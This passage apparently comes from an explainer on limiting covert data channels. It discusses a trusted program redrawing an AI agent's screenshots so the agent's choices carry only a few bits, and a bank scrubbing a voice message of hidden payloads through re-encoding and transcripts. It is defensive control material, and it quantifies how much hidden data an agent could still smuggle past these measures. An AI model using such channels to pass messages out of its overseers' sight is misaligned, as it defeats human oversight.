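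Redrawing is better here. A trusted program writes the message into a standard window, where every copy of a letter looks the same, then signs and logs the picture. If the application has 500 error messages and the program accepts only those, the agent's choice conveys about 9 bits, and the agent can send 14 such pictures before it reaches the limit.

Redrawing doesn't work if the supplier needs to see a display fault. In that case, a person can take the screenshot on a computer the agent doesn't control.

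### A voice message

A bank receives a 30-second voice message from a customer, recorded at 48,000 samples a second. The lowest bit of each sample could together hold 180 kilobytes, enough for a malicious program. The bank wants to let through no more than one kilobyte of hidden data, and it also uses the recording to verify the customer's voice.

The program rebuilds the file without its tags and cover art, filters out the high frequencies, converts the sound to 16,000 samples a second and compresses it with an ordinary lossy codec. This destroys payloads in ultrasound and very probably those in the lowest bits, but it might not destroy a payload built to survive compression. Suppose that, relative to the speech, such a payload is 30 dB weaker and the codec's errors are 20 dB weaker. If the errors act like random noise, the Gaussian formula from the previous section gives a maximum of about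 33,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. Practical schemes carry far less, but the bank can't rule out a payload above its own limit.

A neural codec would probably remove more, but it might change the voice. The bank can avoid using one by giving most staff only a transcript. Thirty seconds of speech is about 75 words, or less than half a kilobyte of text. Staff who need to hear the customer's tone get the compressed recording on a computer that can't run unapproved programs. The voice check uses the original recording on an isolated machine.

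Before relying on the transcripts, the bank should compare a sample of them with the original recordings, especially the names, amounts and account numbers. The log records who received which version, so staff can find the original if the customer disputes the transcript.
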